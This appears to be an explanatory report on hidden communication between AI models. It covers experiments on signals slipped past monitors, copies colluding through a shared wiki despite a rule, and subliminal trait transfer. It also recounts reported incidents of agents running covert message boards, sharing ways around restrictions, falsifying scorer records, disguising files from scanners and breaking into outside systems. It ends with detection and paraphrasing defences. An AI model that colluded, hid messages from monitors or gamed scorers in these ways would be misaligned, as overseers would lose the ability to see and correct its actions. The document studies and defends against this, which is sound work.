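Each game transmits one bit, because the receiver chooses between two words. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's two attempts at each pair were independent, its score of 91.7% would mean that about 96% of single attempts succeed (√0.917 ≈ 0.957). A secret number from one to ten would take four such signals, and all four would get through about 84% of the time (0.957⁴). The five-digit number in Bulls-and-Cows would take 15 signals, and all 15 would get through about 52% of the time. These figures are rough because a model might choose a different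 method for a longer message.

The signals Shirnin and Kudelya describe fall into three broad classes. Some were patterns in spelling or layout. Others were words that suited the description but also hinted at the word's role in the game. In the third class, the sender's plan made no sense and the receiver gave an unrelated reason for its choice, but the choice was still correct. They suggest that a sender attempting a complicated scheme may change its style slightly, and that the receiver may notice. That is possible, but a receiver that guesses will be right half the time, so individual examples are poor evidence of this effect.

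The instructions probably made agreement easier. They told both the sender and the receiver about a game with a "target word", and several of the signals relied on the word "target" or a synonym. A receiver that looked for anything related to that idea did not have to guess the exact method. A model recording a number in an ordinary conversation would have no such shared starting point, although a later turn would at least have the rest of the transcript.

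### What the receiver knew

The receiver's instructions also said that it had written the descriptions itself and had deliberately encoded something in them. The receiver was therefore told that there was a signal, roughly where it was, and that there were only two possible answers. Shirnin and Kudelya saw no successful coordination in a few informal trials without this warning. They did not test this case systematically, but it matters most for hidden memory, and the models that hosted Hangman had no warning either.

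A user's question can also serve as a warning. If a user asks a model for the secret number it said it had chosen, the model has some reason to search its earlier replies for a record of the number. But it still has to suspect that such a record exists, and none of these experiments shows that models suspect this without being told.

The inspector looked only for plain statements of the answer and, by design, let spelling patterns through. The 91.7% figure therefore measures how often a signal got past a casual reader, and a detector that searched for signals might have caught many more. Shirnin and Kudelya checked 100 of the inspector's decisions by hand and found them reasonable.

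Other models could read some of the signals too. The next table gives the percentage of pairs on which one model's receiver correctly read a signal from another model's sender, after inspection.

| Sender | Read by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Read by GPT-OSS 120B | Read by Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 70 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83 | 100 | 67 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 60 | 40 | 100 |

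This comparison exaggerates the advantage of sharing a model. Shirnin and Kudelya used only 30 pairs, chosen because all three models had already succeeded on them with their own copies. That guarantees the three scores of 100%. GPT-OSS 120B succeeded on only 38.7% of the full set, so some of its successes on these 30 pairs were probably lucky guesses, which another model's receiver would not be expected to repeat. A fair comparison would test every combination on all 300 pairs.

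The 83% figure means that Gemini 3.1 Pro could read most of GPT-OSS 120B's signals, even though the two models come from different companies and had not arranged a signal. A monitor that knew about the game might also be able to read them.

On the same 30 pairs, the researchers also told the sender to mislead the receiver into choosing the wrong word. When Gemini 3.1 Pro also had to conceal the signal, it succeeded every time. A sender that can point to either word only has to point to the wrong one, so this result adds little.

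### A quiz on a shared wiki

Tan and colleagues studied whether up to 128 copies of a model would agree on a meeting place. The experiment is a simplified version of one of the cases in 2026 in which real agents used shared websites as message boards against their developers' intentions.

All the copies take the same four-question quiz at the same time. Each question asks for the share of workers in construction jobs in a different American state, and the answers are random numbers, so no model could have learned them in training. Each copy's private notes contain two of the four answers. For each question, half the copies have the answer and half need it.

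The copies can all read and edit a wiki that has no search function and no list of pages. In each round, a copy may add text to one page, then read one page, then answer. To read a page, it has to type the exact title, so it finds another copy's answer only if it picks the title that copy used. The instructions forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's, and never mention that the other players are copies.

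Tan and colleagues define the collusion rate as the share of missing answers that a copy gets right after reading another copy's page. The average rate across five models rose from 17% with 2 copies to 56% with 128. The rate increased for all five, but the models differed widely.

| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.5% | 73.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.2% | 58.4% | 86.5% |
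| Qwen3 4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.5% | 22.0% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 3.1% | 12.7% |

Larger groups collude more mainly because a copy looking for the answer needs only one other copy to have posted it under the title it reads. Suppose each copy with the answer posts it under that title with probability π. If h such copies act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − π)ʰ. When π is 0.2, that chance is 20% with one copy, 59% with four and 83% with eight. It rises more slowly in real groups because some copies look under titles that hardly any others use. After allowing for this and for copies that post guesses, Tan and colleagues used the results from pairs to predict those for groups of 4 to 16 copies to within about two percentage points in a typical case.

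A model's size did not determine how much it colluded. Copies of Qwen3 32B posted the answers they held in only 3% to 7% of rounds, whereas copies of the 8B version did so in 86% to 90%.

### The rule, and the example of others

The rule against sharing reduced collusion in many models but did not eliminate it. Tan and colleagues ran 14 models in groups of 16, with and without the rule. Removing the rule raised collusion in eight models, lowered it in two and made no clear difference in four. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule but did so in 55% of cases without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 hardly used the wiki in either version. Gemma 3 27B colluded in 73% of cases with the rule and 62% without it. The ban may have made sharing more likely by mentioning it, but Tan and colleagues did not test that.

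In groups of 32 or more copies, four of the five models colluded more than their behaviour in pairs predicted. In two of them, the reason was precedent, meaning that copies responded to what they could see others had done. In groups of 64, Gemma copies posted their own answer in the next round 38% of the time after reading a page with 16 to 31 notes, and 68% of the time after reading one with 32 to 63.

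Copies that read longer pages might have differed in some other way, so the researchers tested the effect directly by showing pairs of Gemma copies a real page from a 64-copy game. The share that posted rose from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large group. In Qwen3 8B, precedent affected the copies that needed answers. In pairs, 23 of the 72 copies that had read a page with no note from the other copy later stopped using the wiki and guessed, while none of the 28 that had seen another copy's note did.

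Mixed groups colluded less than single-model groups did on average. The rate was 44.8% for four copies of Qwen3 8B and four of Gemma, compared with an average of 55.5% for eight copies of either model alone. Mixed groups colluded less because the two models rarely chose the same titles at the start. Two Qwen copies picked the same title 30% of the time and two Gemma copies 64% of the time, but a Qwen and a Gemma copy matched only 5% of the time. Each model's copies therefore mostly found answers on pages that their own model had written.

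Some advantage of this kind is mathematically inevitable. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities with which two models choose title i, then

½(Σpᵢ² + Σqᵢ²) − Σpᵢqᵢ = ½Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)².

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so on average over the two models, copies of the same model match each other at least as often as they match copies of the other model. The two rates are equal only if the models have identical preferences.

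The quiz tests whether copies can agree on where to meet, but not whether they can hide anything, since they wrote the answers on the wiki in plain words that anyone who opened the right page could read. A model leaving a signal in a paragraph faces a comparable problem when it chooses which feature of the text to use, but it must also conceal the signal. A single conversation is also closer to the two-copy game, where the rate was between 0% and 34%, than to a group of 128.

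### Can shared weights act as a secret key?

Two people can keep a message private if both have a key that nobody else has. Two copies of a model have identical weights, so they might be able to derive a key from those weights without exchanging one. This would work only if both copies derived the same key and outsiders could not.

In tests with several models, researchers gave the sender and receiver the same list of numbers to use as a key and let the sender choose how to encode a short message. OpenAI's o3-mini was good at this, but DeepSeek and Gemini models decoded its messages as well as another copy of o3-mini did, so having the same weights gave the receiver no advantage.

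In a second experiment, the sender and receiver each had to come up with the key on their own by naming a bird species. GPT-4.1 could decode about half of the messages it had encoded correctly, and other models did less well. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on phrases that mentioned one species. The fine-tuned model used that species as its key more often, and no other model could decode its messages. Training can evidently make a model favour a key that other models do not, though here the researchers chose which one.

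A favourite makes a poor key against anyone who can run the same model. Suppose both copies draw a key from the same probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the largest of which is m. They agree with probability

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ² ≤ m(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) = m.

An outsider who always guesses the most likely key matches the sender with probability m, which is at least as often as the second copy does. The outsider can find this key by asking the model for a key many times. The company that runs the model can always do this, and anyone else can if the model is public. Copies could use their shared weights to hide a message from a human reader or a monitor built on a different model, but not from a monitor that runs the same model with the same instructions.

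The models also made basic mistakes. When the researchers asked o3-mini to hide a message in harmless-looking text, it often ignored the key it had been given or made errors in the encoding. Tools for running code would have prevented many of those errors, but it had none.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a model responds more strongly to text in its own style, which would be another advantage of shared weights. They had Gemma, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B rewrite the same wiki notes, then showed each version to copies of all three. Gemma's version had a strong effect on all three models. After adjusting for such differences between writers, the researchers found no general tendency for models to respond more strongly to their own notes. When they asked each model which notes it had written, only Gemma showed any ability to tell. It said it had written 37% of its own notes and 19% of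 the others'.

Telling copies that their weights were identical had a limited effect in the quiz too. It raised collusion among four Gemma copies by 18 points, because more of them posted their answers. It did not help them find each other, since they already put more than 90% of their first notes under one title. The increase largely disappeared in groups of 16 or more.

### Traits that pass through training

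Text can carry a signal that depends on shared weights and that nobody can read, but the receiving model has to be trained on the text. Cloud and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*. They gave a model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything from the lists except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a second model on them. When the second model started from the same weights as the first, it named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

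The effect also occurred with harmful traits, and with computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers. It mostly disappeared when the two models started from different weights. The first model's trait slightly changed the probabilities of everything it wrote, so it could pass the trait on without intending to or choosing an encoding.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let both models start from the same weights, and let d be the small change that gave the first model its trait. Write J for the table of numbers that says how much each output changes when each weight changes. The first model's outputs then differ from the original ones by about Jd. Training the second model to copy those outputs, with squared error as the measure of its mistakes, moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The part of that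 movement that lies along d is proportional to

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The second model therefore never moves away from the first model's trait and normally moves towards it, even if the text is unrelated to the trait. If the second model starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the result no longer follows.

When Cloud and colleagues put the lists of numbers in a model's input instead of training the model on them, it did not pick up the trait. A later turn in a chat reads the transcript but is not trained on it, so it could not receive a signal this way. A later version of the model could, if the developer trained it on the earlier version's conversations. Filtering those conversations for suspicious content might not prevent this, since the lists in the experiment had already been filtered.

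## What deployed agents have been seen to do

In 2026, OpenAI's agents set up message boards without being asked and used them to pass notes between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They wrote the notes in an internal software store in one case and on public wikis in the other. Both cases happened during training or testing, not in a product that customers use, but they are still the best evidence of what models do when no experimenter has suggested leaving a message.

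### The July message board

In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found one another through a shared store of software packages. They had sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three, who work for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. About 700 of the agents later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

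Most of the agents that joined in had a task they could not do. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents wanted a way to trick the automatic scorer. Excluding files, just over half of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could sort by type shared information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests.

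One exchange was a full handover of work. About ten hours after the board started, a new agent discovered that it had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget left. It asked for the founder's "PRIOR_FULL_NOTES", and the founder posted a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent read it, skipped a check the founder had already made, and went on to direct hundreds of other agents. Recomputation can't explain this, because the file held results of work the new agent had not done.

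Some agents also seem to have left notes for themselves. The machines they ran on sometimes reset, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues report that agents apparently began to back up their notes there. An agent that read its own notes after a reset was in much the same position as a later turn that has lost its earlier private reasoning, except that the agent had a separate place to keep notes.

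### Readable, but hard to follow

The agents wrote each message as a folder name. The founder's first message was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", a request for ideas about a flaw whose output no other part of the program used. Anyone who could list the folders could read it.

OpenAI's staff saw this kind of activity before the break-in. One team noticed an agent using an earlier board around 26 May. On 27 June, responders linked a security alert to agents using the store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise how much the messages mattered.

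The agents stored files in folder names. They converted each file to base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and split it over hundreds or thousands of names because each name could hold only so many characters. The result looked secretive, but any programmer can reverse it. Wijk and colleagues decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified. Most of the others were damaged or incomplete. The researchers opened far fewer files than they decoded, so they can't say much about what the unopened files contained.

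The agents also used cryptography to prove who wrote a message, but not to keep anything secret. On 13 July, after one agent had posted under another's name by mistake, some of them started adding digital signatures, which leave a message's text readable. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day.

The investigators still found the messages hard to interpret and often needed a lot of context, while other agents often understood them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, copies have some advantage over outsiders in reading each other's shorthand, though the similar tasks could explain this without shared weights.

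The agents ran on the same model but did not start with the same conventions. On 9 July, one of them made a folder for incoming messages, called it a "MAILBOX" and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently independently, made a similar folder and called it an "INBOX". It then tried to leave a message in another agent's inbox, but that agent didn't have one. The practice spread after other agents saw an inbox and copied it. Copies in Tan and colleagues' simulated wiki quiz had similar trouble when they picked different page titles.

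### What the private reasoning disclosed

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full private reasoning, in which they discussed the board quite openly. Before its first message, the founder wrote, "Could communicate via cache names!" Another agent called the store "a covert mailbox among agents". OpenAI traced the habit back through earlier training runs by searching the reasoning from those runs. It says, with hindsight, that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

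At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions so that the scorer would believe they had solved their tasks properly. About 7% succeeded in small trials. But they did not try to disguise their reasoning, and seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at it. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Their openness is therefore weaker evidence about models that expect their reasoning to be read and may, like GPT-6 Astra, respond by writing less.

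Wijk and colleagues found few signs that agents were trying to deceive people. In one of the clearer cases, an agent described a malicious change to a Hugging Face project as temporary diagnostics. Agents tried to get past automatic security checks much more often. One agent stated in its reasoning that it planned to disguise part of a file so that a scanner would not recognise it, which is a simple form of hiding information.

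These findings depend heavily on AI. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to search them. The model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. The investigators also could not interpret some passages of reasoning. Terse notes about a technical job are often obscure, so these passages are not a sign of a deliberate code, but they limit how confident anyone can be that the reasoning contained none.

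### The wiki posts

From May to July, OpenAI agents also traded answers on public wikis. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the posts and published their findings on 4 September. They counted about 18,000 posts on the sites they examined and suspected that agents had made roughly 17,000 of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents used 3,700 different names on the main site, DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The number of agents may differ, because one agent may have used several names.

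The programmer Simon Willison sets out the researchers' timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026):

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test edits on a wiki's practice page |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam |
| 16 June | Agents begin a week in which they make about 13,000 edits |
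| 22 June | The posts stop |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on another topic |

The agents were looking up facts on the web against a time limit, and they left each other the answers, along with ways around OpenAI's restrictions. All of this was in plain text that anyone on the internet could read, and some of it was signed with names such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. Some of these public posts even gave tips on hiding behaviour from human monitors, Fortune (2026) reported.

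The agents did more to stop people from deleting the posts than from reading them. On 19 June, an agent noticed that a moderator was removing pages in alphabetical order. It posted a warning that named a backup page whose title began with three Zs.

OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The outside researchers worked from the public posts, which don't show the agents' private reasoning.

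Nobody has established how so many agents came to choose the same little-used wiki. Willison suggests that they may have learned to do so in training. If agents that happened to use DseWiki got better scores, reinforcement learning could have made later versions of the model more likely to go there from the start. The preference would then be stored in the model's weights, and the agents could meet at DseWiki without ever having agreed to.

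### Unasked, but not untrained

OpenAI's account suggests that training encouraged the agents to leave messages, though no one told them to. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the software store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to write their own.

OpenAI found a similar pattern elsewhere in training. An agent would leave notes in a shared location, often as extra memory for itself or just to test a system. Another agent would find them, conclude that other agents were present, and start a conversation. Training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI thinks the idea came from an official tool that lets its models work in teams, and that the models learned to imitate the tool when it was switched off. In one of the training runs for the model that led the July attack,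 the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased the old messages. Two days later, agents that had trained while the earlier message board existed built a new one, using folder names instead of text files. They could do this without the old messages because the habit was still in their weights.

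Training seems to have accidentally rewarded agents both for leaving readable notes and for looking for them. This would be harder with hidden notes, because an agent can understand a plain request for help as soon as it finds one but would take a coded paragraph for ordinary text.

Other companies' models have done something similar. The law firm Steptoe reports that in cybersecurity tests at UK AISI, separate runs, mostly of Anthropic's Mythos 5, left instructions and files in a public code repository, where later agents picked them up. But the 1,200 agents on the July board were at most about 6% of those OpenAI had launched, and OpenAI describes improvised channels in training as rare. The chance that an agent joined in could rise with task difficulty and the amount of reasoning it did.

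It may also be less likely in products. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software it uses for customers, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. However, OpenAI measured break-ins, and an agent can leave a note without breaking into anything.

### Why hidden messages would be missing from these cases

The agents in these cases left messages that influenced what other runs did. They wrote the messages in ordinary words and put them outside the conversation, so none of these cases is an example of a model hiding information in a normal reply for a later turn to read. People found the messages by looking for text they could recognise, which was very unlikely to turn up information hidden in that way.

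The July investigators selected the 1.2 million entries that began with "zz", the agents' usual opening, from about 20 million in that part of the store. They found most of their transcripts by searching for the same two letters. They and an OpenAI researcher also checked the other 18.8 million entries and saw nothing that looked like intentional communication, but a message that an agent had disguised as a routine request for a software package would not have looked like communication.

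Further searching has so far found more readable messages. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites after the wiki report came out. In a follow-up article, Fortune (2026) described nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and over 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. These finds make open message boards look more common than they did in July, but they don't show how often agents use hidden ones.

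Developers can get round this problem by testing for concealment directly, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, but such tests measure what a model can do when asked. The closest example of a model doing this unasked in a system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) is still the notes that an early version of Claude Opus 4 wrote to its later instances, and the model's instructions had invited that kind of behaviour.

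## Detecting and removing hidden information

A developer who suspects that a model hides messages in its replies can try to detect, read or destroy those messages. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a monitor might flag the paragraph about otters that hides a seven as odd without finding the number. Software that rewrote the paragraph might erase the seven even if nobody knew it was there, but the developer would then have no evidence that the model had hidden anything.

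### Cleaning up the text

The simplest defence is a program that puts text into a standard form before a model reads it again. It deletes characters that don't show on the screen, replaces lookalike letters with the usual ones and makes the spacing uniform. It can also count what it removes and raise an alarm when the count is high.

This works well against the encodings it targets, such as the invisible record in Salem and colleagues' time bomb. Models can also discover such tricks by themselves. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model that Skaf and colleagues trained against a word filter learned to replace banned characters with near-identical ones. Converting lookalikes to their standard forms before filtering would have caught this.

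Cleaning the characters leaves the wording alone, so a message in the choice of words or the order of sentences passes through unchanged.

### Monitors that look for odd wording

A second model can read each reply and score how suspicious it seems. In one of Roger and Greenblatt's experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo read a question and its answer and scored the answer from 0 to 1, where any score above 0.5 counted as suspicious. This caught crude methods, such as packing a message into long invented abbreviations.

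Roger and Greenblatt then let the hiding program run the same check on its own answers and replace any flagged answer with an ordinary one. The program now avoided the penalty and still got an average of 2 bits per answer past both the monitor and a paraphraser. A model that can predict what a monitor will flag can therefore still hide some information, though less.

Anwar and colleagues argue that suspicion scores can miss hidden information in text that looks normal, and can flag strange text that is a harmless side effect of training. For example, OpenAI's o3 sometimes uses odd words in its reasoning, and it is unclear whether they mean anything.

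An older approach compares a text's statistics with those of text known to be free of hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues point out that this is circular for a language model's reasoning, because collecting clean examples requires a way to tell which ones are clean. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) add in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* that any fine-tuning changes a model's word statistics, so a change is weak evidence of a hidden message. When they fine-tuned models to hide one bit in every token, the statistics mostly stayed within the range that heavy fine-tuning normally produces.

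Westphal and colleagues also calculate that a model could hide ten bits per token with almost no change in its statistics, but their example is too optimistic because it assumes that the token that encodes the message is always the model's second choice. Ten bits per token means 1,024 equally likely messages at each step, and the second choice can stand for only one of them. The model would usually have to pick a much less likely token, which would show up in the statistics.

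### Paraphrasing

Rewriting a reply in other words could destroy a message in the wording without anyone having to find it. Roger and Greenblatt set up the first systematic test of this for language models, which had four steps:

1. An encoder answers a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the encoding tries to recover the bits from the rewritten answer.
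4. A judge compares the quality of the answers before and after.

The researchers wanted to overestimate what a model could hide, so most of their encoders were programs that could call GPT-4 any number of times. They used the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the paraphraser, since a model capable of understanding a hidden message might pass it on. They used 256 general instructions and 254 maths questions.

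If the message has n bits and a fraction f of messages arrive intact, they estimate the amount of information that gets through as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

For a 30-bit message that arrives intact 10% of the time, C is about 2.5 bits. The formula treats the other 90% of messages as completely scrambled, so it underestimates the information that gets through when a message arrives partly intact. Two other estimates gave similar results.

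Without paraphrasing, some encodings carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Paraphrasing almost always cut the amount to below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the encodings that damaged the answers most still carried more than 1 bit. One version of the paraphraser also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it.

A weak paraphraser can still let a surprising amount of hidden information through. Suppose the decoder and the paraphraser each spot an n-bit message with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through when the decoder spots it and the paraphraser doesn't, so an average of about nq(1 − q) bits get through per answer. With a 30-bit message and q at 0.9, that is 2.7 bits.

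Roger and Greenblatt conclude that a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte makes encoded reasoning mostly useless. The limit offers less protection against a model passing on a single secret. At that rate, a number from one to ten (3.3 bits) needs about a kilobyte of text, and the five-digit number in Bulls-and-Cows needs about five kilobytes, which would fit in a few long replies. But 3 bits is an average, not a reliable rate, so a model would have to repeat the message until enough of it survived.

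Paraphrasing lowered performance only slightly on maths, but on general instructions the rewritten answers did 8% worse in the judge's comparisons. At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite GPT-4's answers added 5% to the cost and about 50% to the waiting time.

Anwar and colleagues have since tested paraphrasing as a defence against codes they planted in a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3 30B to summarise loan applications and, in a separate run, to accept or reject each loan from the summary alone. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which was encoded in the summary but never mentioned. Without the code, a reader could get about 70% of decisions right from the applicant's finances.

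One paraphraser used instructions adapted from Anthropic's and made light changes. The other was instructed to disrupt anything that could carry a hidden message. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for four of the codes.

| Where the code was | No rewriting | Light rewriting | Heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first code | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Formatting, second code | 100 | 96 | 74 |
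| Choice of words | 100 | 84 | 38 |
| Sentence structure | 100 | 50 | 52 |

All four codes were simple, but light rewriting reliably removed only the one in the sentence structure. Several scores fell well below 70%, so the model had evidently learned to rely on the code and made little use of the finances.

Heavy rewriting also damaged the summaries. A model that compared samples before and after found that heavy rewriting lost or changed relevant facts in 16% of them, compared with 3% for light rewriting. In one case, the rewrite labeled a yearly expense total as monthly. When another model judged summaries that contained no hidden code, heavy rewriting cut its accuracy from 67% to 59% on loans it should have rejected, probably because vague wording hid the bad news.

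Information carried by what a text means can survive rewording, because a faithful paraphrase has to keep the meaning.

Computer code is also hard to paraphrase. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of two function calls whose order might encode a bit. A weak paraphraser may be unable to determine whether swapping them would break the program. It may also be unable to replace an unusual example or a large prime number with another that works as well. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising such choices in training, for instance when a model doesn't use the standard example of something.

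The planted codes may not resemble those that models would develop by themselves. Anwar and colleagues note that a code learned through reinforcement learning could be noisier and easier to destroy.

### Changing the text and watching what happens

A causal test can show whether a feature of the text affects what a model does later. The experimenter changes the suspected carrier, keeps the visible meaning the same, and runs the later turn many times on both versions. If B is the behaviour of interest, the effect is

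E = P(B | original text) − P(B | altered text).

Any change might disturb the model, so the experimenter also needs a third version with an equally large change to something that nobody suspects.

In a test of this kind, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give political opinions that matched the user's. The user gave only a birth year and said whether they liked the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model had to work out which election that was. One version learned to record the election by choosing among 18 stock opening sentences. Its opinions matched the user's 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a version that answered directly.

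Another version learned to open with one of the same 18 sentences at random and did no better than answering directly. So the improvement came from the information in the choice of sentence, not from the extra words. The code was still hard to learn, and in two of the six training runs the model never used it accurately. Schulz and colleagues used the same logic as the random-sentence test when they corrupted one value of a hidden record.

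An experimenter could test for a secret number by swapping text between conversations. Suppose the logged private reasoning shows that the model chose seven in one conversation and three in another. The experimenter swaps the two otter paragraphs, removes the reasoning and asks for the number in many copies of each conversation, much as Baldelli and colleagues did with their forked games. If the paragraphs carried the numbers, the answers should swap too, whereas a model that simply favours seven would answer seven in both conversations.

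Anthropic has used a larger version of the causal test to look for hidden reasoning. It collects a trained model's reasoning on problems the model got right and has another model paraphrase that reasoning. It then fine-tunes one copy of the original, less-trained model on the reasoning as written and another on the paraphrases. If the trained model needed a code in the wording, the copy fine-tuned on paraphrases should do worse.

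According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, both copies solved about 86% of the maths problems. A copy trained on empty reasoning solved 16%, so the reasoning was useful.

Anwar and colleagues argue that neither possible result of this test is conclusive. Equal scores could mean that there was no code or that the code survived the paraphrasing. A lower score for the paraphrased copy could mean that the paraphrasing removed a code or damaged the reasoning. The maths scores also can't reveal a hidden message to a later turn if the message has nothing to do with maths.

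They propose comparing two readers instead. One is the model that may know the code, and the other is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Let R₁ and R₀ be the suspected model's accuracy on a task with and without the text, and S₁ and S₀ the trusted model's. The difference in how much the text helps them is

G = (R₁ − R₀) − (S₁ − S₀).

In one experiment, models learned to use code words while keeping track of coin flips. The text raised accuracy by 52 points for a model that knew all four code words and by 37 points for one that knew only two, so G, the difference, was 15 points. In the loan experiment, G was between 27 and 52 points for every code, including those that light rewriting had missed.

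This test can also raise false alarms. With one formatting code, the trusted model got only 48% of the loans right, partly because the summaries were in an unfamiliar style. It got 65% when Anwar and colleagues had it first rewrite each summary in its own style. A gap can also appear just because the trusted model is less capable.

The comparison works only on tasks where the hidden information matters, and it misses messages that wouldn't affect behaviour until much later. A model that recognised the test could also do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues think this would be difficult, because the model would have to match the trusted model's score without knowing which model that was.

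The trusted model sometimes worked out what the code words stood for, and did so more often when it had more time to reason about the coin flips. In another test, GPT-4.1 learned to write its reasoning in a cipher, and unmodified GPT-4.1 models extracted more from that reasoning than GPT-5 models did. This may be because models from the same family interpret text in similar ways, though Anwar and colleagues say GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference.

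They also trained a small paraphraser to make the coin-flip text as useful to a trusted model as to the one that knew the code. The paraphraser nearly closed the gap between the two models by making the hidden information readable rather than removing it. However, training it required a model that already knew the code.

### Reading the activations

People with access to a model's weights can look for a hidden message in its activations. They can use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the activations at one layer. To train a probe, researchers need many examples for which they already know the right answer.

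Westphal and colleagues fine-tuned models to copy a four-letter secret from their instructions into 32 tokens of ordinary-looking text, one bit per token. They collected activations from 1,000 replies with different secrets and trained a separate probe for each of the 32 bits. For most of the encodings, the probes on the last layer predicted 95–100% of the bits correctly. Probes on the models before fine-tuning predicted about 60% correctly.

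The last layer also determines the model's next token, so those probes may have been detecting the choice of token rather than a separate sign that the model was hiding something.

In a further test, Westphal and colleagues scrambled the bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. The bit probes detected a difference from the original model in only three of eight cases. Another kind of probe, which predicts the secret directly and doesn't require knowledge of the encoding, did better in six of the eight cases than it did on the original models. The two exceptions were the versions of Ministral 8B in which the researchers had retrained all the weights.

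These probes require the model's weights, an unmodified version for comparison and a set of known secrets. A company could meet these requirements for its own models, but an auditor who sees only the replies could not. Westphal and colleagues also warn that an attacker might train a model without leaving the traces these probes detect.

Researchers have also tried to read encoded text without knowing the code. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. They asked it 50 questions, such as the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, and it answered 72% correctly.

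Fang and Marks then used the logit lens, a technique that shows which token a model would produce if its calculation stopped at an earlier layer. In the middle and later layers, the likeliest token was often the English word that the model was about to write in cipher. This worked best at layer 58. The steps were as follows:

1. Apply the logit lens to every token of the encoded reasoning.
2. Drop repeated words and words in which the model had little confidence.
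3. Ask a smaller model to turn the remaining fragments into readable paragraphs.

Another model graded how closely the results matched the real reasoning. Results from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, and dropping low-confidence words raised the scores further.

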